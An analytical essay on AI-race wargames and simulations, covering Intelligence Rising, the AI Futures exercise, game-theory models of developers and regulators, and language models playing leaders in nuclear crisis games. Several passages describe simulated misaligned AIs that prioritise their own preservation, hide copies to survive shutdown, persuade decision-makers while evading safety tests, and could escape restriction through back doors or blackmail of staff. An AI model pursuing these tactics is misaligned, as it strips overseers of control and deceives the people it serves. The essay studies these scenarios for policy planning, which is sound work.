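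The session produced twelve clusters of patterns. Technology companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. They urged governments to take AI safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. Companies usually sided with their home governments, forming an American and a Chinese bloc, both of which spied. When one bloc came close to radically transformative AI, the other often attacked to stop it. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, someone often broke the agreement.

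The study gives few counts of these patterns and mostly describes their frequency with words such as "often" and "usually". Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the study. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent of one another.

A further difficulty is that the rules themselves encourage several of the patterns:

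| Pattern in the games | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the US does | An American takeover has to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or in court |
| Elections distract the US government | The US team faces an election every two turns |
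| Parties break AI treaties | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it complies or defects |
| A race with several winners ends badly | Each winner rolls separately for safety |

These rules may be realistic, but evidence for that has to come from outside the game. The rule about separate rolls has especially large effects. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 per cent of the time and three only 51 per cent. Developers who shared their safety methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so extra systems would add less danger.

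Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. This finding is harder to attribute to the rules, because the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk and had spoken about safety in their roles. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and none had delayed, a true rate of delay above about 7 per cent would be unlikely.

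That rate would still describe people playing this game. A company team reaches its goal by deploying, and it does so in the last turn, so the players don't have to live with the result. A real chief executive would, and might be more careful. But a real chief executive would also have investors and a fortune at stake, which could push toward deployment, so the rate could be too high or too low.

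Some teams did pause development before they reached the top of the technology tree, and the facilitators recall that this often prevented a catastrophe. This is weaker support for a pause than it sounds, because the facilitators decided how much the extra time improved safety. The games show that a pause works if extra time makes AI safer, but someone sceptical of a pause would dispute that it does.

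### Who can play China, or a Republican president?

The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The client groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, but the study lists no category for government bodies.

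Players generally portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and at least as serious about AI safety as the American one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that after years of running such games they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But they also report that players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, and that they don't know whether the confident players were accurate. Western AI specialists may play China as the careful government they would like to deal with. The facilitators can't tell from the games whether this is happening or the players understand Chinese policy, so they changed their minds based on the least reliable simulated agent in the game.

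The same problem affects their conclusions about American politics. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually destroyed trust and agreements, and tended to end badly for the world. They also found that even American players were not good at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Players varied widely in how they played Republican presidents, which the facilitators interpret as real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but it could equally reflect poor role-play. Gruetzemacher nevertheless told Axios in 2025 that AI races are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now".

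The set of actors is also narrow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their game concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although startups have developed many of the most innovative systems. In early versions, they added teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it. These teams rarely affected the outcome, but that result depends on what the facilitators allowed them to achieve.

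*Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says the developers built the game so that decision-makers could stress-test their assumptions. The game suits that purpose well, because a minister who assumes that allies will keep a treaty may learn something when an allied player breaks one. But it can't reliably estimate how often real governments would break treaties.

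### How the AI Futures exercise works

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The exercise starts partway through that scenario, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times, each time with 8 to 14 people for about four hours. Players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

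In the AI Futures exercise, players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese government and the head of the leading AI company. One person may represent a whole group, such as everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the AI Futures team facilitates. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes 30-minute rounds that each cover a few months, with AI improving at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts. In Intelligence Rising, progress depends instead on what the teams invest.

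The other large difference is that a person plays the AI. Adler, who played it, began by rolling dice to set its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. He rolled an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of humanity's good. The AI's motives therefore vary from game to game, whereas RAND's script left them unknown.

### Plan A and Optimal China

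The organisers sometimes change an assumption about one of the actors, and one person has described playing two such variants. The first resembled a scenario called Plan A, in which the US government is more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect, and leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily because they managed to pause. In the other variant, Optimal China, China's government was the competent and worried one, and would accept neither a serious risk of human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The remaining players acted roughly as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

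The player's explanation is bargaining power. A government accepts a deal only if it prefers the deal to having none. The United States has more computing power and international influence, so without a deal it expects to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. If the United States proposes a pause, China gladly accepts almost any terms that give it a share of the future. But if the American government and the leading company don't care about the risk, China has nothing they want in exchange for a pause. In the game, China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

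As an invented example, suppose the future is worth 100 points. If the race continues and humans keep control, the United States expects 90 points and China 10, but an AI takeover leaves both with nothing. A pause removes the risk of takeover, but the United States loses 5 points because of the delay.

Suppose that in Plan A the US government puts the risk of takeover at 30 per cent. It then expects 63 points from the race, so it can offer China up to 100 − 5 − 63 = 32 points and still gain from the pause. If China puts the risk at 10 per cent, it expects 9 points from the race, so any offer between 9 and 32 suits both countries. Suppose that in Optimal China the US government sees no risk and China puts it at 30 per cent. The United States then expects 90 points from the race and can offer at most 5, but China expects 7 without a deal, so no offer suits both. If China were more afraid, it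 would settle for less, but the United States would still have little to gain from a pause.

A planner can learn from this argument without trusting the game. A plan that relies on "a cautious great power" to arrange a pause doesn't specify whether that power is ahead. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The idea that China could lead a pause while behind failed in this way in the Optimal China game.

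The two results are much weaker evidence of what would really happen. The player reports only one game of each variant. If humans had an even chance of winning each game, this pair of results would still occur one time in four. If each variant had been played three times with the same result every time, the chance would fall to one in 64.

The variants may also have differed in ways other than which government was cautious. Different people can play the same role differently, and the AI's goals were drawn at random, so one game could have had a more dangerous AI than the other. Running more games would average out these differences, but it would not correct a wrong assumption shared by all the games, such as how much Brazil fears the United States.

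One of the organisers thought the Chinese side could have been bolder. He agreed that its position was difficult but wanted to replay the variant with China pressing for a deal much earlier. If China won that game, the lesson would change from "China cannot lead a pause" to "China has to start early".

The starting date matters for the same reason. In Optimal China, play began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. The AI Futures Project starts the standard exercise in April 2027 because this is the last point in its scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The designers think major governments are unlikely to intervene before an AI can automate research engineering, but will consider extreme measures once one can.

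Starting the game nine months before the end is a reasonable way to keep the opening believable, but it biases the comparison towards plans that governments can carry out at once. Hardening infrastructure, negotiating ways to verify a pause and building trust all take years, so plans that rely on them are at a disadvantage unless the organisers credit some teams with earlier preparation.

### A human playing a superhuman AI

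Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably have made better plans than he did in the role. A human player can therefore make the AI too weak, and a defence that beats the player may fail against a real superintelligence.

The opposite error is also possible, because the other players know that the character is supposed to be brilliant. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an account of another wargame, shows how this can decide the result. The players faced an AI that had openly gone rogue, and they unplugged servers all over the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because such an AI would probably find some way to regain power, perhaps one they would never think of.

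They may have been right, but nobody had to work out how the AI would do it, so their belief about superintelligence decided the game's outcome. In terms of the shutdown example, they assumed that nearly all the harm *h* remains even when compliance *c* is close to 1. Anyone who assumes this will reject every shutdown plan that comes too late to catch every copy, however well people carry it out.

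Persuasion raises the same question. The player who described Optimal China reported that an AI could take over by persuasion early in the game, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Once AIs were capable enough, everyone important needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited any conflict between their human users. Even an AI that obeyed its developer's written rules could become dangerous, because it could influence the people who rewrote them. The company's safety tests missed this because they covered mainly flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided.

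The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. Still, he thought the possibility was reason enough for developers to make their systems defer more strongly to human control and, in particular, avoid unduly influencing users. His doubt matters because someone at the table decides whether a president believes an AI adviser, without any measurement of persuasion. If players give in too easily, the exercise will overrate plans that keep AI away from decision-makers and underrate plans that rely on officials to resist it.

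### How many AIs are there?

Another reader of the same account objected that between one and four AI factions was far too few for the game. He expected most of an AI's goals to come from its instructions and the software around it, so copies of one model could pursue thousands or millions of different goals.

An organiser replied that each faction's computing power is what matters. The copies running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions and made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Smaller AIs could cause trouble or raise the alarm, but they had little power. At one stage the public also had access to the most advanced AIs. This changed little, although it might have mattered more if there had been a pause.

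The reply is a good reason not to give every AI its own player, but it does not show that a large faction would act as one. In the game, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, and control of the computers and the instructions became important during a power struggle inside an AI company. If a few unified factions hold most of the power, a planner's first priority is containing them, but if each faction can split, defenders might gain more from finding AIs that will report on the others or work against them.

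### Improvised rulings

A participant in another AI Futures game wanted to trust that the simulated world would respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt that the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings. He thought he had learned about as much from a similar game that took an hour and a half as from the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours.

Improvised rulings let players try anything, but they make the success of an unusual plan depend on one busy person's opinion of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a similar problem in Intelligence Rising, where facilitators ruled differently on some actions, including attempts to nationalise a company. If one facilitator lets a nationalisation succeed and another blocks it, the difference is not evidence about the plan's merits.

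Stricter rules also have drawbacks. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes rigid teaching games that became so abstract they no longer resembled reality, or in which learning the rules crowded out the lesson. A few of the college's seminars have since tried simpler games in which language models speed up the rulings. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version of the AI Futures exercise in which language models play the other characters, so that nobody from the AI Futures team has to facilitate. Games would be much easier to repeat, but the models' judgements would need checking, as a facilitator's do.

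Publishing the rules would help with either kind of adjudicator. A reader who offered to work on the online version asked for a description of the exercise's mechanics, noting that the AI 2027 website contained very little about them. Outsiders can inspect the rules of Intelligence Rising in much more detail, so they can see that some of its patterns come from the rules.

### From the exercises to AI 2027 and back

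The AI Futures exercise and the AI 2027 scenario have influenced each other. The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario. The scenario now supplies the exercise's starting point and its pace of AI progress. A new game that unfolds much like AI 2027 is therefore only weak confirmation of the scenario.

A forecast that draws on wargames can miss strategies the players didn't think of, as an exchange about the scenario's more hopeful ending shows. In that ending, people restrict a misaligned AI called Agent-4 before it can escape. A reader asked why Agent-4 had not prepared by planting a back door in the company's network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaking damaging information about employees who wanted to restrain it. One of the scenario's authors called this perhaps the best objection they had received. He answered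 that some of these strategies might be risky for the AI, and that it might be much better at AI research than at company politics. He also said that none of this had happened in their wargames, "perhaps" because the players lacked imagination.

He was right to be cautious about the wargames. If no human player tried a strategy, it may be a bad one, or people may fail to think of it during a busy half-hour round. A planner who takes that as evidence that an AI would not try it will underprepare.

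In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in AI 2027 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. If the same ratio held later, the Chinese players would have more than thirteen months instead of nine. That might be enough time for an earlier and bolder attempt at a deal, which could change which plan looks best. But the scenario's governments had not yet faced the decision to pause in 2025, so the grading does not test whether a real president would propose a pause, whether China would accept one, or whether either would believe what an AI adviser told them.

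## Computed models of developers, regulators and users in an AI race

The outcome of a role-played race depends on a dozen people and a facilitator's rulings. If researchers replace both with rules, they can run the race thousands of times and change one assumption at a time. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his collaborators do this to study when governments should make AI developers work safely. They use evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread through a population whose members copy strategies that succeed.

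### The race and the copying rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers racing through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe one skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers either always work safely, never do, or start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

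Developers then compare earnings. One whose strategy earned *f*1 adopts another developer's strategy, which earned *f*2, with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*b*(*f*2 − *f*1))).

The parameter *b* sets how strongly payoff influences copying. If the other strategy earned 20 more, a developer copies it with probability 0.88 when *b* is 0.1, the value Han and colleagues used, but only 0.55 when *b* is 0.01. When *b* is 0, the probability is 0.5 regardless of payoff. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random. The researchers calculate the share of time a population of 100 developers spends on each strategy in the long run.

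### When regulation helps

An example shows how the case for regulation depends on *p*. Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race has 100 steps, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The prize is then worth 100 per step, and other income and costs are small enough to ignore.

Two safe developers share the prize and each earn 50 per step. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and would each earn 75 without setbacks, so each expects 75(1 − *p*). An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and expects 150(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets nothing. If half the population is safe and half unsafe, safe developers average 25 and unsafe ones 112.5(1 − *p*).

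| Setback risk *p* | Earnings if all are safe | Earnings if all are unsafe | Average for unsafe developers in a half-and-half population (safe ones earn 25) | Effect of a rule that makes everyone work safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 90 | Costs each developer 10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 45 | Gains each developer 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 11.25 | None, because safe work spreads anyway |

Regulation helps only when *p* lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.33 and 0.78 here. Regulation is useless above that range, and developers lose by obeying it below that range. The range widens when more than two teams race, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

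The claim that regulation can do harm needs qualifying, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. They also considered setbacks that spread to other developers, and these boundaries did not change, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the race. In the example with *p* = 0.2, the rule lowers each developer's payoff by 10. If each setback also did more than 50 units of harm to outsiders, the expected harm would exceed 10 and the rule would be worth having.

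The best policy also depends on the length of the race. When the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, Han and colleagues find cases in which governments should encourage faster, riskier work. Data on the AI race are hard to get, so they relied on theory and could not say which case applies to real developers.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on people. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Unsafe work was faster and paid more in every round, but a winner who had always worked unsafely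 had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Winners who had worked unsafely only part of the time faced a proportionally smaller risk.

| Maximum risk of losing everything | Unsafe choices predicted with strong copying (*b* = 2) | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

A planner using the theory would expect nearly all unsafe work to end if the risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent. The increase had no detectable effect on people's behaviour, even though they had good reason to respond. At 90 per cent, two companies that always work safely can expect about 59 units each, while two that never do can expect about 7 each.

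In the main analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title names, is weaker. People who were ahead after both sides had played safe were less likely to choose unsafe work, but this difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p*-value 0.048) and not in another (0.113). The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

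People did not behave as the original model predicted, so the researchers revised it, adding the group facing a 10 per cent risk and a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies the opponent. The revised model fits best with *b* = 0.01, which means that payoffs barely guide copying. At *b* = 0, its four strategies are symmetrical, and it would give 50 per cent unsafe choices at every level of risk. The researchers calibrated *b* to the same data, so the good fit does not validate the model. The low value of *b* also makes the model less useful for comparing fines or subsidies, because these work in the model only by changing payoffs.

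### Adding users and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) includes regulators' own interests in a game with three populations. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Adopting safe AI is worth 4 to the user, while adopting unsafe AI is worth 0.8 in one version of the game and −0.4 in another. The developer and the regulator also receive 4 each when a user adopts. Complying lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, and being caught breaking the rules lowers it by 1.5.

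If users adopt AI without looking at the regulator's record, the regulator receives its payoff of 4 whether or not it enforces the rules. It saves money by not enforcing them, and developers then have no reason to comply. One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Another is conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. Under conditional trust, when developers comply, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 4 minus the cost of enforcement, and a regulator that doesn't enforce them earns nothing. Enforcement therefore leaves the regulator 3.5 better off if it costs 0.5, but 1 worse off if it costs 5.

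Alalawi and colleagues found that conditional trust leads to safe AI and widespread adoption when enforcement is cheap, but is not enough when enforcement is expensive. They recommend that governments help users find out which regulators are effective. A later model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), treats trust as checking an AI system less often. If users trust completely, developers can shift more and more risk onto them.

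### Language models take over the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language-model agents. Three agents played the user, the developer and the regulator, and all three ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The agents received the payoffs in words and could not communicate. Some games lasted one round and others lasted ten.

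The value of conditional trust in one-round games depended on who was playing:

| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o agents | Mistral Large agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | Users trust, developers comply, regulators enforce | Mostly the same | Users distrust, developers and regulators defect |
| High (5) | Conditional trust is not enough | Still mostly trust and compliance | Users distrust, developers and regulators defect |

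A government deciding whether to publish its regulators' records would get different answers from the theory and the two sets of simulations. According to the theory, it should make enforcement cheap before publishing. The GPT-4o results support publishing whether enforcement is cheap or expensive, while the Mistral results support not publishing. With expensive enforcement and unconditional trust, the Mistral agents already mostly trusted, complied and enforced, so giving users access to the regulator's reputation made outcomes worse.

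Buscemi and colleagues do not state in the main text how many games they ran for each setting, so small differences could be noise. But the most common outcome reversed between GPT-4o and Mistral, and Buscemi and colleagues treat this as a warning that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of human sample.

Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral agents dipped and then recovered. Giving one agent a short personality description, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, made distrust and defection the main outcome in most cases, even with GPT-4o.

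Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the agents combine the payoffs with what their training data contain about real users, companies and regulators. If so, the agents' choices might reflect something useful that the theory leaves out. But the agents may instead have trouble with the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the two-company race with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. Larger models may do much better. Anyone using them as stand-ins for companies should still run such a test first, because an agent can give a plausible answer even when it has the state of the race wrong.

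### Newer models in the race

Pham and colleagues also compared seven newer models with the people from the race experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. The disagreement that Buscemi and colleagues found therefore persisted in later models.

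GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but a planner also needs to know how agents react to changes. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of people's choices. No single factor stood out for GPT-5.4-nano, and the assigned risk was the strongest predictor for two of the Gemini models. A planner who used those two models to test higher penalties would probably greatly overestimate how well penalties work on people.

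The language models also varied less than people did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. Variety matters when one reckless developer can spoil the race. If one in ten developers is reckless, a race among five will include at least one reckless developer about 41 per cent of the time. A simulation whose agents all resemble the average developer would miss that risk.

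### Which agents resemble real companies and regulators?

None of these studies compares its agents with real companies or regulators. The experiment is evidence that people don't follow the strong-copying rule, but its participants were online recruits with an average age of 28 who played for a few pounds, whereas a company has lawyers, investors and months to decide. Han co-wrote the 2019 race model, the regulation model, the human experiment and both language-model studies, so other research groups have yet to check much of this work.

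The copying rule is especially doubtful for a race to very advanced AI. It describes a large population that sees what each strategy earned and gradually adopts the better ones. Only a few companies are near the front of the AI race, and none has seen a rival win it or cause a catastrophe. Copying is more plausible for routine decisions, such as how long to test a product before release, because companies make them repeatedly and can watch one another.

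Those routine decisions could also provide a test if researchers had records of how long each company spent on safety testing before every release. If companies cut their testing after a rival's rushed launch but hardly changed it when penalties rose, they would resemble the people in the experiment more than the developers in the strong-copying model. The researchers would have to rule out common causes, such as a new chip that speeds up everyone's work. For regulators, they could check whether agencies that oversee cars or medical devices enforce more when their funding depends on it. None of this would show how a company behaves when it believes the final prize is within reach. People who work in AI did face that choice in the role-played races, though without real stakes.

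Without such data, the models are still useful for finding the conditions on which a policy depends. Someone who argues that regulation always makes an AI race safer has to explain why regulators would enforce the rules, and the game with three populations makes it clear when that explanation is missing. A planner can also test one policy with several kinds of agents to see which effects persist. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers increased enforcement in the theory and among GPT-4o agents, and among Mistral agents when enforcement costs were low. That agreement is partly built into the game, since the reward is added directly to the regulator's payoff. Public trust did not reliably increase, and in the ten-round games with low enforcement costs, GPT-4o agents playing users became less trusting as the reward rose.

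## Language models playing national leaders in crisis games

The language models in the regulation game had a few options with known payoffs. In crisis games, researchers have them play presidents or security cabinets managing a confrontation that could end in nuclear war. These games are about wars between states, but a plan for an AI attack also depends on what governments do in a crisis. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against a rogue AI, but nobody played China, a role that a language model could play a thousand times.

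Researchers use language models in crisis games mainly because they cost less than human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts to obtain 48 plays of one crisis. With language models, they could simulate 80 plays of each variation they wanted to try. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, expects models to play thousands of games on questions that would otherwise take decades of history or extremely expensive experiments to study. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add a scientific reason, which is that human wargames vary in their players' backgrounds and moods, their referees and their rules, and even a well-funded programme can't run enough games to separate the effects of each.

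### How a run works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have copied and criticised. Eight agents, all running on the same language model, each lead a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. The instructions give each agent a military and foreign-policy role and tell it that its actions will have real consequences, but don't mention that the world is simulated. A briefing then describes every nation's history and goals and the events so far.

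Each day the agent writes up to 250 words of private reasoning and chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27, which range from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. It can also send any number of messages. Each action changes figures such as military capacity and GDP by a fixed amount set in a table, and a separate language model writes a summary of the consequences. The agents receive this summary before the next day begins.

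Rivera and colleagues found that all five language models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases, agents used nuclear weapons. They warned that the wording of the instructions probably affected the models' behaviour. No people played the game, so the result can't show whether human leaders in the same position would have been calmer.

Some designers let the agent describe its moves in its own words instead of choosing them from a menu. The adjudicator may then have to improvise rulings, as in the AI Futures exercise.

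### Security experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

The game Lamparth and colleagues gave their experts is set in the Taiwan Strait, where a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. Each team advises the president. In the first move, it recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. China then either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo. As in Robot Insurgency, the second move starts the same way whatever a team chose in the first, so the researchers can compare decisions but not test their consequences.

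In the simulated games, a single language model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its decisions. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Human teams responded to China's behaviour but not detectably to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same three results. This is encouraging because a planner who compares plans needs agents that react to changes as people do. But two of the three results were that a change had no detectable effect, and a model that ignored the details of the briefing would match those too.

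Agreement was lower on individual actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they took 16 of the 21 available actions. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human and 80 simulated plays, however, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points would go undetected for an action that half the teams choose. The two newer models matched people on fewer actions than the oldest one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in.

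Counting matching actions also treats every action as equally important. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. The models were instructed to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, possibly because of the first two priorities. A planner who added it to restrain the agents would have had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5.

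The simulated discussions were poor imitations of a cabinet meeting. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to debate the decision. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions made the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to those of the human teams, but also increased the total number of actions the models took, where the gap with the human teams widened. A designer who adjusts discussion length to match one feature of human play can therefore worsen the match on another. Lamparth and colleagues settled on a length after seeing these results, so their final comparison is not a fully independent validation.

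The most serious failure is that changing the simulated players' age, gender or profession made no significant difference to any action, and neither did describing the whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". In RAND's Two Moonshots, by contrast, the advice depended partly on whom RAND had invited. A planner who used these models to test whether a plan would survive a change of government would find that the change made no difference, because the simulation could not represent it. The problem may come partly from having one model write for six people. When Buscemi and colleagues gave a short personality description to a single agent in the regulation game, behaviour changed a great deal.

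The models also abandoned restraint more often than people did. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65 per cent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. A plan that relies on a calm first response to prevent escalation would therefore seem less likely to work if GPT-4o played the leaders than if people did, although the human figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

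The experts, who came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, were also playing the part of national leaders. A model that matched them perfectly would still make any errors that role-players make.

### Business students and six newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in four training simulations, which covered the Middle East, the US-China-Taiwan dispute, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The researchers gave the models the same reading and menus, and counted how often a model picked exactly what the students had picked.

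| Model | Agreement with students, round 1 | Agreement with students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random guessing would agree with the students a third of the time with three options and a sixth of the time with six. So in the second round, every model agreed with the students about as often as guessing would.

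Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start with similar, simple responses, then update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. That would be a serious problem for planners, because a crisis over an AI attack would go through many rounds. But two features of the study could also produce this drop in agreement.

One is the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement and only one round. Its six organisations made three choices each, so it supplied 18 of the 63 decisions in round 1 and none of the 45 in round 2. If Gemini had matched the students on all 18, it would have matched them on 16 of the other 45, or 36 per cent, which is close to its 33 per cent in round 2. Gemini is unlikely to have matched every wildfire decision, so the true effect is probably smaller, but part of the apparent decline comes from dropping this simulation.

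The other is the published prompt, which asks the model to decide for all the governments, in both rounds, in a single answer. The models therefore had to make their second choices without knowing how the first round had turned out, whereas the students heard and discussed the results before choosing again. A fairer test would give the models the results between rounds, as Rivera and colleagues did with their daily summaries.

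The study also does not measure how often people agree with each other. It compares each model with one group's choice, but another group of students might have chosen differently. Gemini's 54 per cent agreement in round 1 would be as good as anyone could expect if two groups would agree only half the time, but poor if they would agree nine times in ten.

About a third of the models' explanations were based mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few on defeating an adversary. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models may be unable to represent the full range of strategic thinking, particularly that of leaders who care mostly about power.

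### Changing the game changes the leader

In a study by Payne of King's College London, simulated national leaders gave great weight to power. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The action could differ from the announcement.

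At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The models had eight ways to back down, from a symbolic concession to surrender, but never chose any of them. A version of GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and the comparison with MBA students, so a model can use cooperative language in one game and launch nuclear strikes in another.

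The rules help explain the result. In each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes while its opponent escalates therefore automatically loses territory. Threats to destroy cities also count for much less until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wants to make such threats has a reason to use a small one first. The models didn't see the numbers assigned to the actions on the menu, but they could see who was gaining territory.

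The briefings also discourage concessions. One says allies will defect if the leader backs down. Another says the side that strikes first will probably survive and that hesitating means annihilation. A third warns that defeat would destroy the regime and says "all options must be considered". A human player who took these briefings literally might refuse to concede too.

Still, the game did not entirely determine how the models behaved. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly. GPT-5.2's game was the only one of the 21 in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne attributes this difference mainly to the deadline, but acknowledges that he can't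 fully separate its effect from that of the scenarios, since the games with deadlines included the ones about a first strike and regime survival.

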